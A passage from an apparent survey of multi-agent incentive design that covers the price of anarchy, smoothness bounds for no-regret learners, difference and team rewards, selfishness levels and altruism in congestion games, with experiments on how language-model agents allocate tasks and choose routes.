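Whether agents join a scheme willingly also depends on what they get by staying out. Yan and colleagues' main baseline is the equilibrium without incentives, which suits a scheme that collapses if anyone refuses. But an agent in Cleanup may be able to refuse to pay and still eat the apples. If the cleaner keeps cleaning anyway, each of the other two can get 12 by staying out. For all three to join willingly, the cleaner needs at least 2 and the others at least 12 each, a total of 26. Only 24 is available, so no set of payments between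 them can satisfy everyone.

### Measures for learning systems

Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can describe a group whose interests partly conflict. They proposed four measures for Harvest, and later researchers often report some form of them.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward of all agents, divided by the number of steps |
| Equality | 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ \|*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ\| / (2*n* Σᵢ *r*ᵢ), which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient |
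| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect rewards |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play, rather than knocked out by a beam, at each step |

In the Cleanup example, equality is 0.67 for permanent cleaning, 1 for taking turns and 0.88 for the mixture. Equality would also be 1 if every agent had a reward of only 1, so it should be read alongside efficiency. It isn't meaningful when penalties bring the total reward to zero or below. Sustainability can also mislead. Steady picking over 1,000 steps gives an average near 500, and a field stripped within 200 steps gives less than 200, but a Cleanup team that leaves the water dirty until step 800 would score over 800.

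The measures are most useful when they move in different directions. In Harvest, efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, but peace kept falling, so measuring welfare alone would have missed the fighting. When only one of twelve agents had a beam, that agent took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others. Inequality was also higher on maps whose layout let agents keep others out.

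### How language models divide things

A designer might leave the choice to a language model that acts as the allocator. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models of that time in this role. Each model assigned questions to twelve smaller models of unequal ability over about 100 rounds. Efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to their cost, and fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got. The overall score multiplies the two, so it is itself a social objective. In the Cleanup example, multiplying total reward by equality gives 16, 21 and 20.3, which favours taking turns, unlike the Nash product.

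| Allocator | Score | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 36.46 | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient so far | 31.24 | 0.250 | 122.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 30.13 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| Random choice | 27.63 | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 17.97 | 0.415 | 44.26 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian preference, but the table suggests that the models gave up a lot of equality and gained little efficiency in return. Every model was less fair than random choice, and none reached an efficiency above 70, whereas a simple rule that pursued efficiency reached 122. One reason is that some of the strongest general-purpose models relied on the recipients' initial ratings rather than their later performance. The allocators also kept only the three most recent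 turns of their history, so some of the gap may reflect poor information rather than their values.

Instructions changed the balance between fairness and efficiency. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain its choice in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Threatening ten of the models with penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by about 6.

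Models have also rarely used payments to even out a division. In one of Hosseini and Khanna's problems, giving each of three people one good leaves them with 45, 40 and 45, and there are 5 units of money to hand out. Giving all 5 to the second person makes everyone equal. People proposed this in 55% of answers, GPT-4o in 8%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, and the other two models never did. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually picked the equal division when they could choose from a list, so their difficulty was partly in finding it.

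More recent models can also be demanding when they are among the recipients. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models and people the same divisions of ten items among four recipients. People judged their own share acceptable 73% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Terra did so 30% of the time. When a swap that hurt neither side was available, all the models took one in over 80% of cases, compared with under half for people, but most models never accepted a loss to help someone else. An agent this strict could reject a division that is better than its fallback, which individual rationality alone would not predict.

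The standard the models applied also depended on the question. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the three models whose reasoning Han and colleagues analysed mostly checked it against a fairness rule, such as whether it came to a quarter of the total value. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered their own gain. Han and colleagues recommend having a model report the criterion it applied. The instructions could also name the criterion, but this did not work reliably on the older models. When Hosseini and Khanna told GPT-4o that it cared about minimising inequality, only about 17% of its answers minimised it, and the other models did worse.

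## Measuring how much self-interest costs the group

Once a designer has chosen a social objective, they can measure the loss from self-interest by comparing the outcome the agents reach on their own with the best available outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the objective is welfare, the agents reach a welfare of 2 when they could have reached 6. Theorists usually express the loss as a ratio, here 6/2 = 3, because ratios can be compared across systems of different sizes and can often be bounded without finding the equilibria.

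Most of this theory concerns costs, such as travel time, rather than rewards. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. With rewards, each ratio is the best achievable welfare divided by the equilibrium's welfare, so a larger ratio still means a larger loss. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so both prices are 3. In the stag hunt, the price of anarchy is 8/2 = 4 and the price of stability is 8/8 = 1.

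If the price of anarchy is close to 1, every equilibrium is nearly as good as the best outcome, so a remedy can improve the outcome only slightly. The price of stability shows how good an outcome a designer could reach by steering the agents to the best equilibrium, for instance with better starting policies, without changing their incentives. Steering would eliminate the loss in the stag hunt but would not reduce it in the prisoner's dilemma.

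Many games lie in between. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) simulates a game with seven agents and three equilibria. The equilibria differ in welfare, and none gives the highest welfare possible in the game. The paper's learning rule is designed to find the best of the three. For it to target the highest possible welfare instead, it has to treat every action as acceptable to the agents, however much they could gain by switching to another.

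### Pigou's two roads

The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either of two roads. The wide road takes 1 minute however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes *x*/1000 minutes when *x* drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it, and their total travel time is 1,000 driver-minutes.

If only *x* drivers took the narrow road, the total travel time would be *x*²/1000 + (1,000 − *x*) driver-minutes. This is lowest at *x* = 500, when drivers spend a total of 250 minutes on the narrow road and 500 on the wide road. The price of anarchy is therefore 1,000/750 = 4/3.

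The loss comes from an externality. With *x* drivers on the narrow road, each spends *x*/1000 minutes there and also delays the others by a total of about *x*/1000 minutes. At *x* = 500, these add up to 1 minute, the same as the travel time on the wide road. But drivers consider only their own travel time, so they keep joining until the narrow road is no faster than the wide one.

The best split makes nobody worse off, since half the drivers still take 1 minute and the other half take 30 seconds. But it doesn't help the slowest drivers, so a designer who cares only about the worst-off driver would put the price of anarchy at 1.

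Garrido-Merchán applies the example to independently trained agents that share a resource, where, as in the prisoner's dilemma, better optimisation would not reduce the loss. Giving such agents more options can even leave them worse off, which is known as Braess's paradox. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, use a network with two routes. Each route has one link with a fixed cost of 1 and one link whose cost equals the fraction of agents using it. When the agents split evenly, each has a total cost of 1.5. If a zero-cost shortcut is added between the two variable links, the first agent to take it has a cost of only about 1, so others follow until all of them use it and each has a cost of 2. Going back to an old route would also cost 2, so no agent gains by switching. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a drop in welfare after agents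 get more actions may reflect the correct equilibrium of the new game rather than a failure of training.

### A bound that covers many games at once

Working out the ratio game by game is slow, and in large systems nobody knows the equilibria. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, identifies a condition that limits it for whole classes of games. Let *C*(*s*) be the total cost of an outcome *s*, and *C*ᵢ(*s*) the part that agent *i* pays. Take another outcome *o*, and suppose that one agent switches to its action in *o* while all the others stay at *s*. That agent's cost would be *C*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ). A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes *s* and *o*, these costs add up to no more than a fixed mixture of the two totals:

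Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≤ λ*C*(*o*) + μ*C*(*s*)

When λ and μ are small, the other agents can do only limited harm to any one agent. If μ is below 1, an upper bound on the price of anarchy follows in a few steps. Let *s* be an equilibrium and *o* the best outcome.

1. No agent gains by switching alone, so *C*ᵢ(*s*) ≤ *C*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) for every agent.
2. Adding this up over the agents gives *C*(*s*) ≤ Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ).
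3. By smoothness, *C*(*s*) ≤ λ*C*(*o*) + μ*C*(*s*).
4. Moving the last term to the left gives *C*(*s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × *C*(*o*).

In a congestion game, agents choose among resources, such as roads, whose cost depends on how many agents use them. The cost is affine if it is a constant plus a multiple of the number of users. For congestion games with affine costs, *Learning in Games* (Foster, Li and colleagues, 2016) lists the values (1, 1/4) when there are very many tiny agents and (5/3, 1/3) when each agent noticeably affects congestion. These values give limits of 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3 and (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

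Both pairs of values come from looking at one road at a time. Suppose the travel time on a road equals its number of users, with *z* users in *s* and *y* users in *o*. If each driver has a negligible effect on travel time, the *y* drivers who would switch to the road each take time *z*, for a combined time of *yz*. Since (*y* − *z*/2)² is never negative, *yz* ≤ *y*² + *z*²/4. The total time on the road is *y*² in *o* and *z*² in *s*, so λ = 1 and μ = 1/4. Pigou's roads reach the resulting limit of 4/3.

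A driver of noticeable size adds to the congestion on the road it joins, so it can find *z* + 1 users there, including itself. The inequality is then *y*(*z* + 1) ≤ (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*z*², which holds for all whole numbers *y* and *z*.

Three agents are enough to reach the ratio of 5/2. Suppose each agent has its own pair of links, A and B, and the cost of using a link equals its number of users. Each agent can use either its own pair or both of the other agents' A links and the next agent's B link. If all three use their own pairs, each has a cost of 2. If all three choose the other option, every A link has two users and every B link has one, so each agent's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. An agent that switched back to its own pair would be the third user of its A link and the second user of its B link, so its cost would still be 5. Since no agent can lower its cost by switching alone, the total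 can stay at 15, which is 5/2 times the 6 they would reach by using their own pairs.

Researchers have found similar bounds for auctions, but not every game is smooth. In Roughgarden's counterexample, agents form a network and each have infinite cost if it is disconnected. If one agent switches from its part in a bad network to its part in a good one, it can disconnect everyone, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. Smoothness bounds can also overstate the loss. When agents each choose one of several parallel roads with affine costs, the worst ratio for equilibria without randomisation is 4/3, but no smoothness argument can prove a bound that low.

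### Learners that never settle

Learning agents may keep changing their actions without reaching an equilibrium. The smoothness bound still applies to them if they are no-regret learners, because only the first step of its proof relies on equilibrium. The smoothness inequality holds for every outcome, including those that are not equilibria.

Let *s*ᵗ be the outcome in round *t*, and let *d*ᵢᵗ = *C*ᵢ(*s*ᵗ) − *C*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*ᵗ₋ᵢ). This is how much lower agent *i*'s cost would have been in that round if it alone had switched to its action from the best outcome. The difference is never positive at an equilibrium, but it can be positive in other rounds.

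1. By definition, *C*(*s*ᵗ) = Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *s*ᵗ₋ᵢ) + Σᵢ *d*ᵢᵗ.
2. By smoothness, *C*(*s*ᵗ) ≤ λ*C*(*o*) + μ*C*(*s*ᵗ) + Σᵢ *d*ᵢᵗ.
3. Since *o*ᵢ is a single fixed action, agent *i*'s average saving over *T* rounds can't exceed its average regret *R*ᵢ/*T*, which compares it with the best fixed action.
4. Averaging over the rounds and rearranging gives:

average total cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × *C*(*o*) + 1/(1 − μ) × Σᵢ *R*ᵢ/*T*

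For no-regret learners, the last term goes to zero, so the bound becomes the same as for equilibria. Suppose 1,000 drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic, use a network where travel time on each road is an affine function of its traffic. If the lowest possible total travel time is 750 minutes and each driver has an average regret of 0.03 minutes, the average total is at most 4/3 × 750 + (1,000 × 0.03)/0.75 = 1,040 minutes. The total in individual rounds can still vary a lot.

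Researchers call the worst ratio for no-regret learners the price of total anarchy. Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, show that smoothness bounds cover a wider set of behaviour than no-regret play, because the proof needs only the sum of the agents' regrets to be small, with each agent's regret measured against one particular action.

How soon the limit applies depends on how fast regret falls. Foster and colleagues show that many standard algorithms approach it quickly if a slightly higher ratio is acceptable. For large agents with affine costs, using a ratio of 2.7 instead of 2.5 makes the extra term in their formula about 0.07 per agent after 1,000 rounds. This assumes that each agent has ten actions and that costs are scaled so that no agent's cost exceeds 1 per round.

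The agents don't have to stay the same either. In *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) let agents leave at random and replaced them with arbitrary new ones. In large congestion games with linear costs, the ratio stays close to 5/2 even if a substantial fraction of the agents changes every round, though that fraction shrinks slowly as the population grows. The agents need low regret over every stretch of rounds. Ordinary no-regret learning is not enough, since an action that was best on average over the whole history may be a poor choice now.

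### What can change the ratio

The figures 4/3 and 5/2 are worst cases over all networks of a certain kind, and selfish driving may do no harm on a particular network. For example, selfish drivers split evenly between two identical roads, which is also the best outcome.

Environments like Harvest and Cleanup have no useful formula for the ratio, so a designer has to estimate it from training runs. With the earlier *SocialJax* scores, the ratio is 420/67 = 6.3 on the open Harvest map and infinite in Cleanup, where separately trained agents scored 0. These ratios only estimate the price of anarchy, because separate training may not have found the worst equilibrium and joint training may not have found the best outcome.

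The ratio also depends on where zero is on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma leaves the agents' incentives unchanged but lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.18. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, an access road that everyone must use before choosing a route. The road doesn't affect which route they choose, but the longer it takes to travel, the closer the ratio gets to 1.

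| Game | At equilibrium | At best | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (welfare) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| The same, with 10 added to every payoff | 22 | 26 | 1.18 | 4 |
| Pigou's roads (driver-minutes) | 1,000 | 750 | 1.33 | 250 |
| The same, after a 10-minute access road | 11,000 | 10,750 | 1.02 | 250 |

A designer could report the difference between the total costs at equilibrium and at best, which the access road doesn't change. Shilov and colleagues keep a ratio but compare savings relative to the cost at which an agent would leave. If Pigou's drivers would stay at home rather than spend 2 minutes, they save 1,000 minutes in total at equilibrium and 1,250 at best, a ratio of 1.25. The access road raises the threshold to 12 minutes and leaves the ratio at 1.25. However, this method requires knowing the threshold, because the ratio depends on it. If the threshold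 were 1.5 minutes without the access road, the ratio would be 750/500 = 1.5.

Units cause a similar problem when they differ between agents. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives a game in which tripling one player's payoffs raises the ratio from 3/2 to 13/8 without changing the equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma above, multiplying one agent's payoffs by ten raises the ratio from 3 to 40/11, or about 3.6. It also changes the best outcome, because welfare is now highest when that agent exploits the other.

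They propose comparing Nash products instead of sums. In their example, the ratio of Nash products is 9/4 whatever the units, and they prove a version of the smoothness bound for this ratio that also covers no-regret learners. The designer still has to choose a zero point, as with any use of the Nash product.

### How learning agents perform against the bounds

A low price of anarchy does not guarantee a good outcome for the group when agents fail the no-regret condition. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) studied drivers who choose between two roads using multiplicative weights, an algorithm that makes a driver less likely to choose a road the slower it has just been. It is a no-regret algorithm only if its steps are small enough, and here the step size stayed fixed.

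If the roads are identical and their cost is proportional to traffic, the price of anarchy is 1. But when one road is crowded, all the drivers shift towards the other at once, by an amount that depends on a number *a*, roughly the number of drivers times the step size. Up to *a* = 8, the drivers settle at an even split. Above that, they overshoot every time and alternate between two lopsided splits. At *a* = 20, the formula predicts that about 99.3% of them take one road in one round and the other road in the next, so the average cost is 1.97 times the optimum. Sticking to either road would have roughly halved a driver's average cost, so the drivers still have regret.

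If the two roads differ, enough traffic makes the pattern chaotic. Shrinking the steps over time eventually restores the guarantee, but with many drivers this may take a very long time, with high costs until then. Foster and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling costs so that no agent's cost exceeds 1 per round. A designer could lose the guarantee by tuning the step size on a small system and leaving it unchanged as traffic grows.

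Language models can do as badly on two identical roads. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini each chose a road every day for 60 days. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone used it. An even split takes 60 minutes and is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so the price of anarchy is again 1. The agents knew their own recent travel times, and the daily message varied.

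| Daily message | Average time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all switched roads every day |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 minutes | About two thirds switched every day |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 minutes | Stayed near an even split |
| The same, with a warning that others may switch to it | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on one road |

With the warning, most agents avoided the emptier road because they expected the others to go there. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its time from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, yet few did, even when the experiment continued to 100 rounds. The crowding was therefore not an equilibrium, and the agents' regret was very large. The crowding also depended partly on the model. Claude Haiku, Gemini, and GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned on showed the same tendency but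 did not get completely stuck. Groups of people stayed near an even split. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

Before relying on a bound, a designer should therefore measure regret as well as total cost. On a road network, it is easy to calculate how long the other road would have taken. In a game like Harvest, measuring regret requires retraining one agent against frozen copies of the others, as in the deviation test described earlier.

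Telling language models about their regret can also change how they play. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had models play a repeated routing game on a Braess network. The models came closer to equilibrium and changed routes less when the prompt summarised the history, gave regrets instead of payoffs and included little information about the others' choices. But when the network's shortcut is open, the equilibrium is bad for the group, so travel becomes slower overall as each agent gets better at choosing its own route.

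Some learners do better than the equilibrium because they learn imperfectly. Carissimo and colleagues put 100 Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of each route's travel time, on their Braess network. Each agent updated its estimate only for the route it had just taken, so its estimates for the other routes went out of date. Average travel time rose gradually towards the equilibrium value of 2, dropped suddenly towards the best value of 1.5, and then began to rise again. The average over time was lowest when each new observation had a weight of about 0.6 to 0.8 in the estimate. When the agents also updated their estimates for the other routes at the same rate, the cycles and the benefit disappeared.

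This benefit is unlikely to last if different people build the agents. When every other agent uses a weight of 0.6, a designer gets the shortest times for their own agent with a weight of about 0.01. Carissimo and colleagues found no single setting that every designer would want to keep. When each designer chose the best setting for their own agent, the group did little or no better than at the equilibrium.

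## Changing what each agent is rewarded for

A designer who builds the agents can write their rewards. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, ask how to turn one objective for a whole system into private rewards for its agents. Each agent must realistically be able to learn to increase its own reward, and when the agents do so, the system's objective must also be high. Wolpert and Tumer point out that this designer has more freedom than a regulator, who has to influence people with goals of their own. The designer also doesn't need an auction or a similar scheme to find out what the agents want, because the designer chose their preferences.

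### The team reward

The simplest solution is the team reward, which gives every agent the social objective as its reward. With welfare as the objective, each agent in the prisoner's dilemma gets 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating adds 2 to an agent's reward whatever its partner does, so the conflict disappears. Every agent can receive the full total because rewards in training are only numbers, whereas a company has to divide its earnings among its workers.

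A shared reward, however, is a noisy signal of each agent's own contribution. Suppose 100 agents choose whether to cooperate, and each one that does adds 2 to the total. If 99 of them choose at random, their choices give the total a standard deviation of about 10, which hides the 2 that the remaining agent can add. Working out whose actions earned a shared reward is called credit assignment.

Noise can also reinforce shirking, because an agent that stood idle while the others worked well still gets a high reward and becomes more likely to stand idle again. These errors average out eventually, but more slowly in larger teams. They probably help explain why agents in the earlier Cleanup experiments did worse with the team reward than when they gave each other's rewards half the weight of their own.

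### The difference reward

The difference reward removes most of this noise. It is the social objective minus what the objective would have been if this agent had done something fixed, such as nothing, while the others acted as they did:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) − *G*(*d*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ)

Here *G* is the social objective, *a*ᵢ the agent's action, *a*₋ᵢ the other agents' actions and *d*ᵢ the fixed default. The second term doesn't contain *a*ᵢ, so it stays the same when the agent changes its action. Any change of action that raises the agent's difference reward therefore raises the social objective by the same amount.

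In the prisoner's dilemma, with defection as the default, an agent that cooperates gets 6 − 4 = 2 if its partner cooperates and 4 − 2 = 2 if its partner defects. An agent that defects gets 0 either way, so the partner's choice no longer affects the agent's reward.

Suppose the objective on Pigou's two roads is to minimise total travel time, and the default is staying at home. Each driver then tries to minimise the time its trip adds to the total. On the wide road this is 1 minute. On the narrow road with *x* drivers, it is *x*²/1000 − (*x* − 1)²/1000 = (2*x* − 1)/1000 minutes. The 500th driver on the narrow road adds 0.999 minutes and a 501st would add 1.001, so 500 drivers take each road, which minimises total travel time.

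The road example also shows how much easier the difference reward is to learn from. Suppose that, early in training, one driver tries both roads while each of the other 999 takes the narrow road with probability 0.9.

| What the driver tries to reduce | Effect of taking the wide road | Variation caused by the other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Its own travel time | 0.10 minutes more | 0.01 minutes |
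| Everyone's total travel time (team reward) | 0.80 minutes less | 7.6 minutes |
| The time its trip adds to the total (difference reward) | 0.80 minutes less | At most 0.02 minutes |

A driver rewarded only for its own travel time quickly learns to take the wrong road. A driver given the team reward would need several hundred trips on each road to detect the right choice, while one trip on each is usually enough with the difference reward.

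*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari) sets two requirements for a private reward. The first is alignment, meaning that a change by one agent raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the social objective. The second is learnability, measured as the difference in expected reward between two actions, divided by the square root of the average variance that remains once the agent's own action is fixed. In the road example, this ratio is about 0.1 for the team reward and about 60 for the difference reward.

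Subtracting any term that the agent's own action can't affect preserves alignment, so a designer can pick the term that gives the best learnability. Under mild approximations, the best term is the average of *G* over the agent's own possible actions. Using a fixed default action instead is usually easier to calculate and still does far better than the team reward. Wolpert and colleagues tested the fixed default on a packing problem in which each of 20 agents chose a bin for one item and the goal was to fill as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with the difference reward used 3.32 bins on average, compared with 7.84 for agents with the team reward and 6.00 for simulated annealing, a standard search method.

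The choice of default can greatly affect performance. In a second experiment, agents chose which music formats to use. A default of choosing every format outperformed a default of choosing none by more than a factor of 100, although both are aligned.

In many environments nobody can calculate what would have happened without a particular agent, so later methods estimate it. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) lists several, including COMA, which estimates each action's contribution by comparing it with a counterfactual baseline, and value factorisation, which splits an estimate of the team's future reward into one part per agent. Designers can also combine difference rewards with potentials, which add a bonus for moving to a more promising state and take it back if the agent leaves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026)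 cites a result that this can speed up learning without changing the equilibria. For teams of language models, *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a shared reward for a correct answer with credit for each agent's own contribution and a reward for using tools well.

Alignment applies only to changes by one agent at a time. In the harsher stag hunt described earlier, where a lone stag hunter loses 10, two hare hunters receive a total reward of 2. If one switches to hunting the stag, the total drops to −7. Both agents hunting hares therefore remains an equilibrium under both the team reward and the difference reward.

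### How much an agent has to care about the others

When an agent has to keep its own reward, for instance because it works for a particular customer, the designer can add a prosocial weight α, so that the agent maximises its own reward plus α times welfare. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest such weight at which a welfare-maximising outcome becomes a Nash equilibrium. A prosocial weight can also help when contracts cover only some of what agents do.

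In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates now gets 3 + 6α by cooperating and 4 + 4α by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good once α reaches 1/2, so the selfishness level is 1/2. At this weight, each agent is indifferent between its two actions, and all four outcomes are equilibria. The gradient for cooperating is 2α − 1, so any weight above 1/2 makes cooperation the dominant action.

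Welfare includes the agent's own reward, so with a weight of 1/2 the agent counts its own reward 1.5 times and its partner's 0.5 times, a ratio of three to one. Defecting raises the agent's reward by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3, so at this ratio the two effects cancel out.

For other games, Apt and Schäfer take each agent's profitable deviations from the best outcome and divide the agent's gain from each by the resulting loss of welfare. The selfishness level is the largest of these ratios. If there are several best outcomes, the selfishness level is the lowest of the values calculated for them. In the prisoner's dilemma the ratio is (4 − 3)/(6 − 4) = 1/2, and in chicken it is (4 − 3)/(6 − 5) = 1.

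Larger groups can need a smaller or a larger weight, depending on the game. If each cooperator gives up 1 to give 3 to every other member, the level is 1/(3(*n* − 1) − 1), which falls from 1/2 with two agents to 1/29 with eleven. If agents instead contribute to a pot that is doubled and split equally, the level is 1 − 2/*n*, which rises from 1/2 with four agents to 0.9 with twenty, because each agent gets back a smaller part of its own contribution.

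Unlike the price of anarchy, the selfishness level doesn't change when the same constant is added to every payoff. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, leaves it at 1/2. The two measures are otherwise unrelated, since a game can have any positive selfishness level together with any price of stability above 1.

The selfishness level has two weaknesses as a guide to choosing the weight. First, it is infinite in some games where agents choose an amount, such as how much to take from a common resource. At the best outcome, taking slightly more gains the agent a little and lowers welfare by far less, so no finite weight removes the temptation. A large weight can still bring the group close to the best outcome. Second, the measure requires only one equilibrium to be good, so bad ones can remain. The stag hunt has a selfishness level of 0, but mutual defection remains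 an equilibrium until the weight exceeds 1.

### Inequity aversion and other social preferences

Some earlier research gave learning agents social preferences that economists had used to explain human behaviour. Inequity aversion, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt formalised in 1999, lowers an agent's reward when the agent has less than others (envy) and when it has more (guilt). Hughes and colleagues applied both penalties to learning agents in 2018. Guilt helped mainly in Cleanup, where it led agents to clean. Envy helped in Harvest, where agents used their beams against those who picked too much.

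Inequity aversion changes the prisoner's dilemma differently from a prosocial weight. Suppose guilt lowers an agent's reward by *g* times the gap between the two rewards, and envy lowers it by *e* times the gap. Exploiting a cooperator then gives 4 − 4*g*, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation once *g* exceeds 1/4. But cooperating with a defector gives −4*e*, which is less than the 1 from mutual defection. The game becomes a stag hunt, so the agents can still get stuck in mutual defection.

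Later work often shares rewards directly. For example, Willis and colleagues extended a measure like the selfishness level to games played over many steps. They estimated how much reward agents must exchange before their interests match the group's. Designers can also describe a preference in a language model's prompt. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) cites experiments by Phelps and Russell in which models given altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish roles changed their donations and cooperation to match.

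### When altruism makes the group worse off

A designer often controls only some of the agents. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies road networks shared by selfish drivers and altruistic ones, such as self-driving cars that count the delay they cause to others. On Pigou's roads, making half of the 1,000 drivers altruistic reduces total travel time to its minimum of 750 minutes. The 500 selfish drivers take the narrow road. An altruist who joined them would travel for half a minute and add half a minute to the others' combined travel time, which is no better than the 1 minute on the wide road, so the altruists take the wide road. On parallel roads that are all open to everyone, altruism never increases total travel time.

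Restricting who can use a road can reverse this. The following network is Brown's example with 1,000 drivers.

| Road | Travel time | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 minutes | Everyone |
| B | *x*/500 minutes with *x* drivers | Everyone |
| C | 1 minute | Group 1 (500 drivers) |

If all the drivers are selfish, group 2 can take B while group 1 takes C. Everyone then travels for 1 minute, and the total of 1,000 minutes is the lowest possible. If group 2 is instead altruistic and group 1 is on B, an altruist who joined B would travel for about 1 minute and delay the others by about 1 minute in total, so the altruists stay on A, where the trip takes 2 minutes. The selfish drivers stay on B because C takes the same time. The total rises to 500 × 1 + 500 × 2 = 1,500 minutes because the altruists leave B to drivers who could have used C without a longer trip.

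This equilibrium depends on ties, and the good outcome is also an equilibrium. But if C took 1.01 minutes, the bad outcome would be the only equilibrium.

Brown proves that this is the worst case for networks of roads joined in series and in parallel, when travel times are affine. Partial altruism can raise total travel time by at most the smaller group's share of the traffic, which is 10% if one driver in ten is altruistic (or selfish) and 50% if half are. The maximum ratio is therefore 1.5, higher than the price of anarchy for wholly selfish traffic, which is 4/3. If travel times grow with the fourth power of traffic, the maximum is 3. When all drivers are altruistic and each has a negligible effect on traffic, they always reach the best outcome.

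Agents that each noticeably affect congestion can get stuck in a bad outcome even if all of them are fully altruistic. This can happen in the earlier three-agent network if the cost of a B link is now half its number of users. When each agent uses its own pair of links, each has a cost of 1.5, for a total of 4.5. When all three use the other option, each has a cost of 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5, for a total of 13.5. From there, a selfish agent would switch back to its own pair because that lowers its cost to 3 + 1 = 4. The others would soon follow, and they would reach the best outcome. But the first switch also raises the other two agents' combined cost by 0.5, so the total doesn't change and a fully altruistic agent has no reason to make it. A fully altruistic agent maximises the team reward, so team and difference rewards can leave agents stuck here too.

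The resulting ratio, 13.5/4.5 = 3, is the worst possible for fully altruistic agents with affine costs. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) reports a price of anarchy of (5 + 4*a*)/(2 + *a*) when each agent gives a weight of *a* to the total cost and 1 − *a* to its own. This rises from 5/2 for selfish agents to 3 for fully altruistic ones. Altruists refuse some switches that would hurt others, so more outcomes are stable, both good and bad. The upper limit on the price of stability falls from 2 to 1, so altruism is more useful if the designer can also choose where the agents start.

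Outcomes are worse still when agents care more about each of the others than about themselves. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) cites a formula under which the price of anarchy is 11 when agents give each of the others nine times the weight they give themselves, and grows without limit as this weight increases. Altruism helps in simpler games where each agent chooses one resource from the same set. In these games, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1 as the weight on others rises to equal the weight on oneself.

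A population of selfish and altruistic agents may also have no stable outcome unless the agents randomise. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2008) gives an example with three selfish agents, one altruist and two identical resources. A resource costs each user 4, 8, 9 or 11 when it has one, two, three or four users.

1. With two agents on each resource, the total cost is 32.
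2. The altruist switches, because a split of three and one lowers the total to 3 × 9 + 4 = 31.
3. A selfish agent on the crowded resource then switches to lower its own cost from 9 to 8.
4. Each resource has two users again, so the altruist switches back, and so on.

With linear costs an equilibrium always exists.

### Hidden effort in teams of language models

When a team shares its earnings, a member may bear the whole burden of an effort that nobody sees but get only part of the benefit. Economists call this moral hazard. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that when effort is hidden and the team must divide exactly what it produces, there is generally no rule for dividing it that makes everyone work as hard as would be best for the team.

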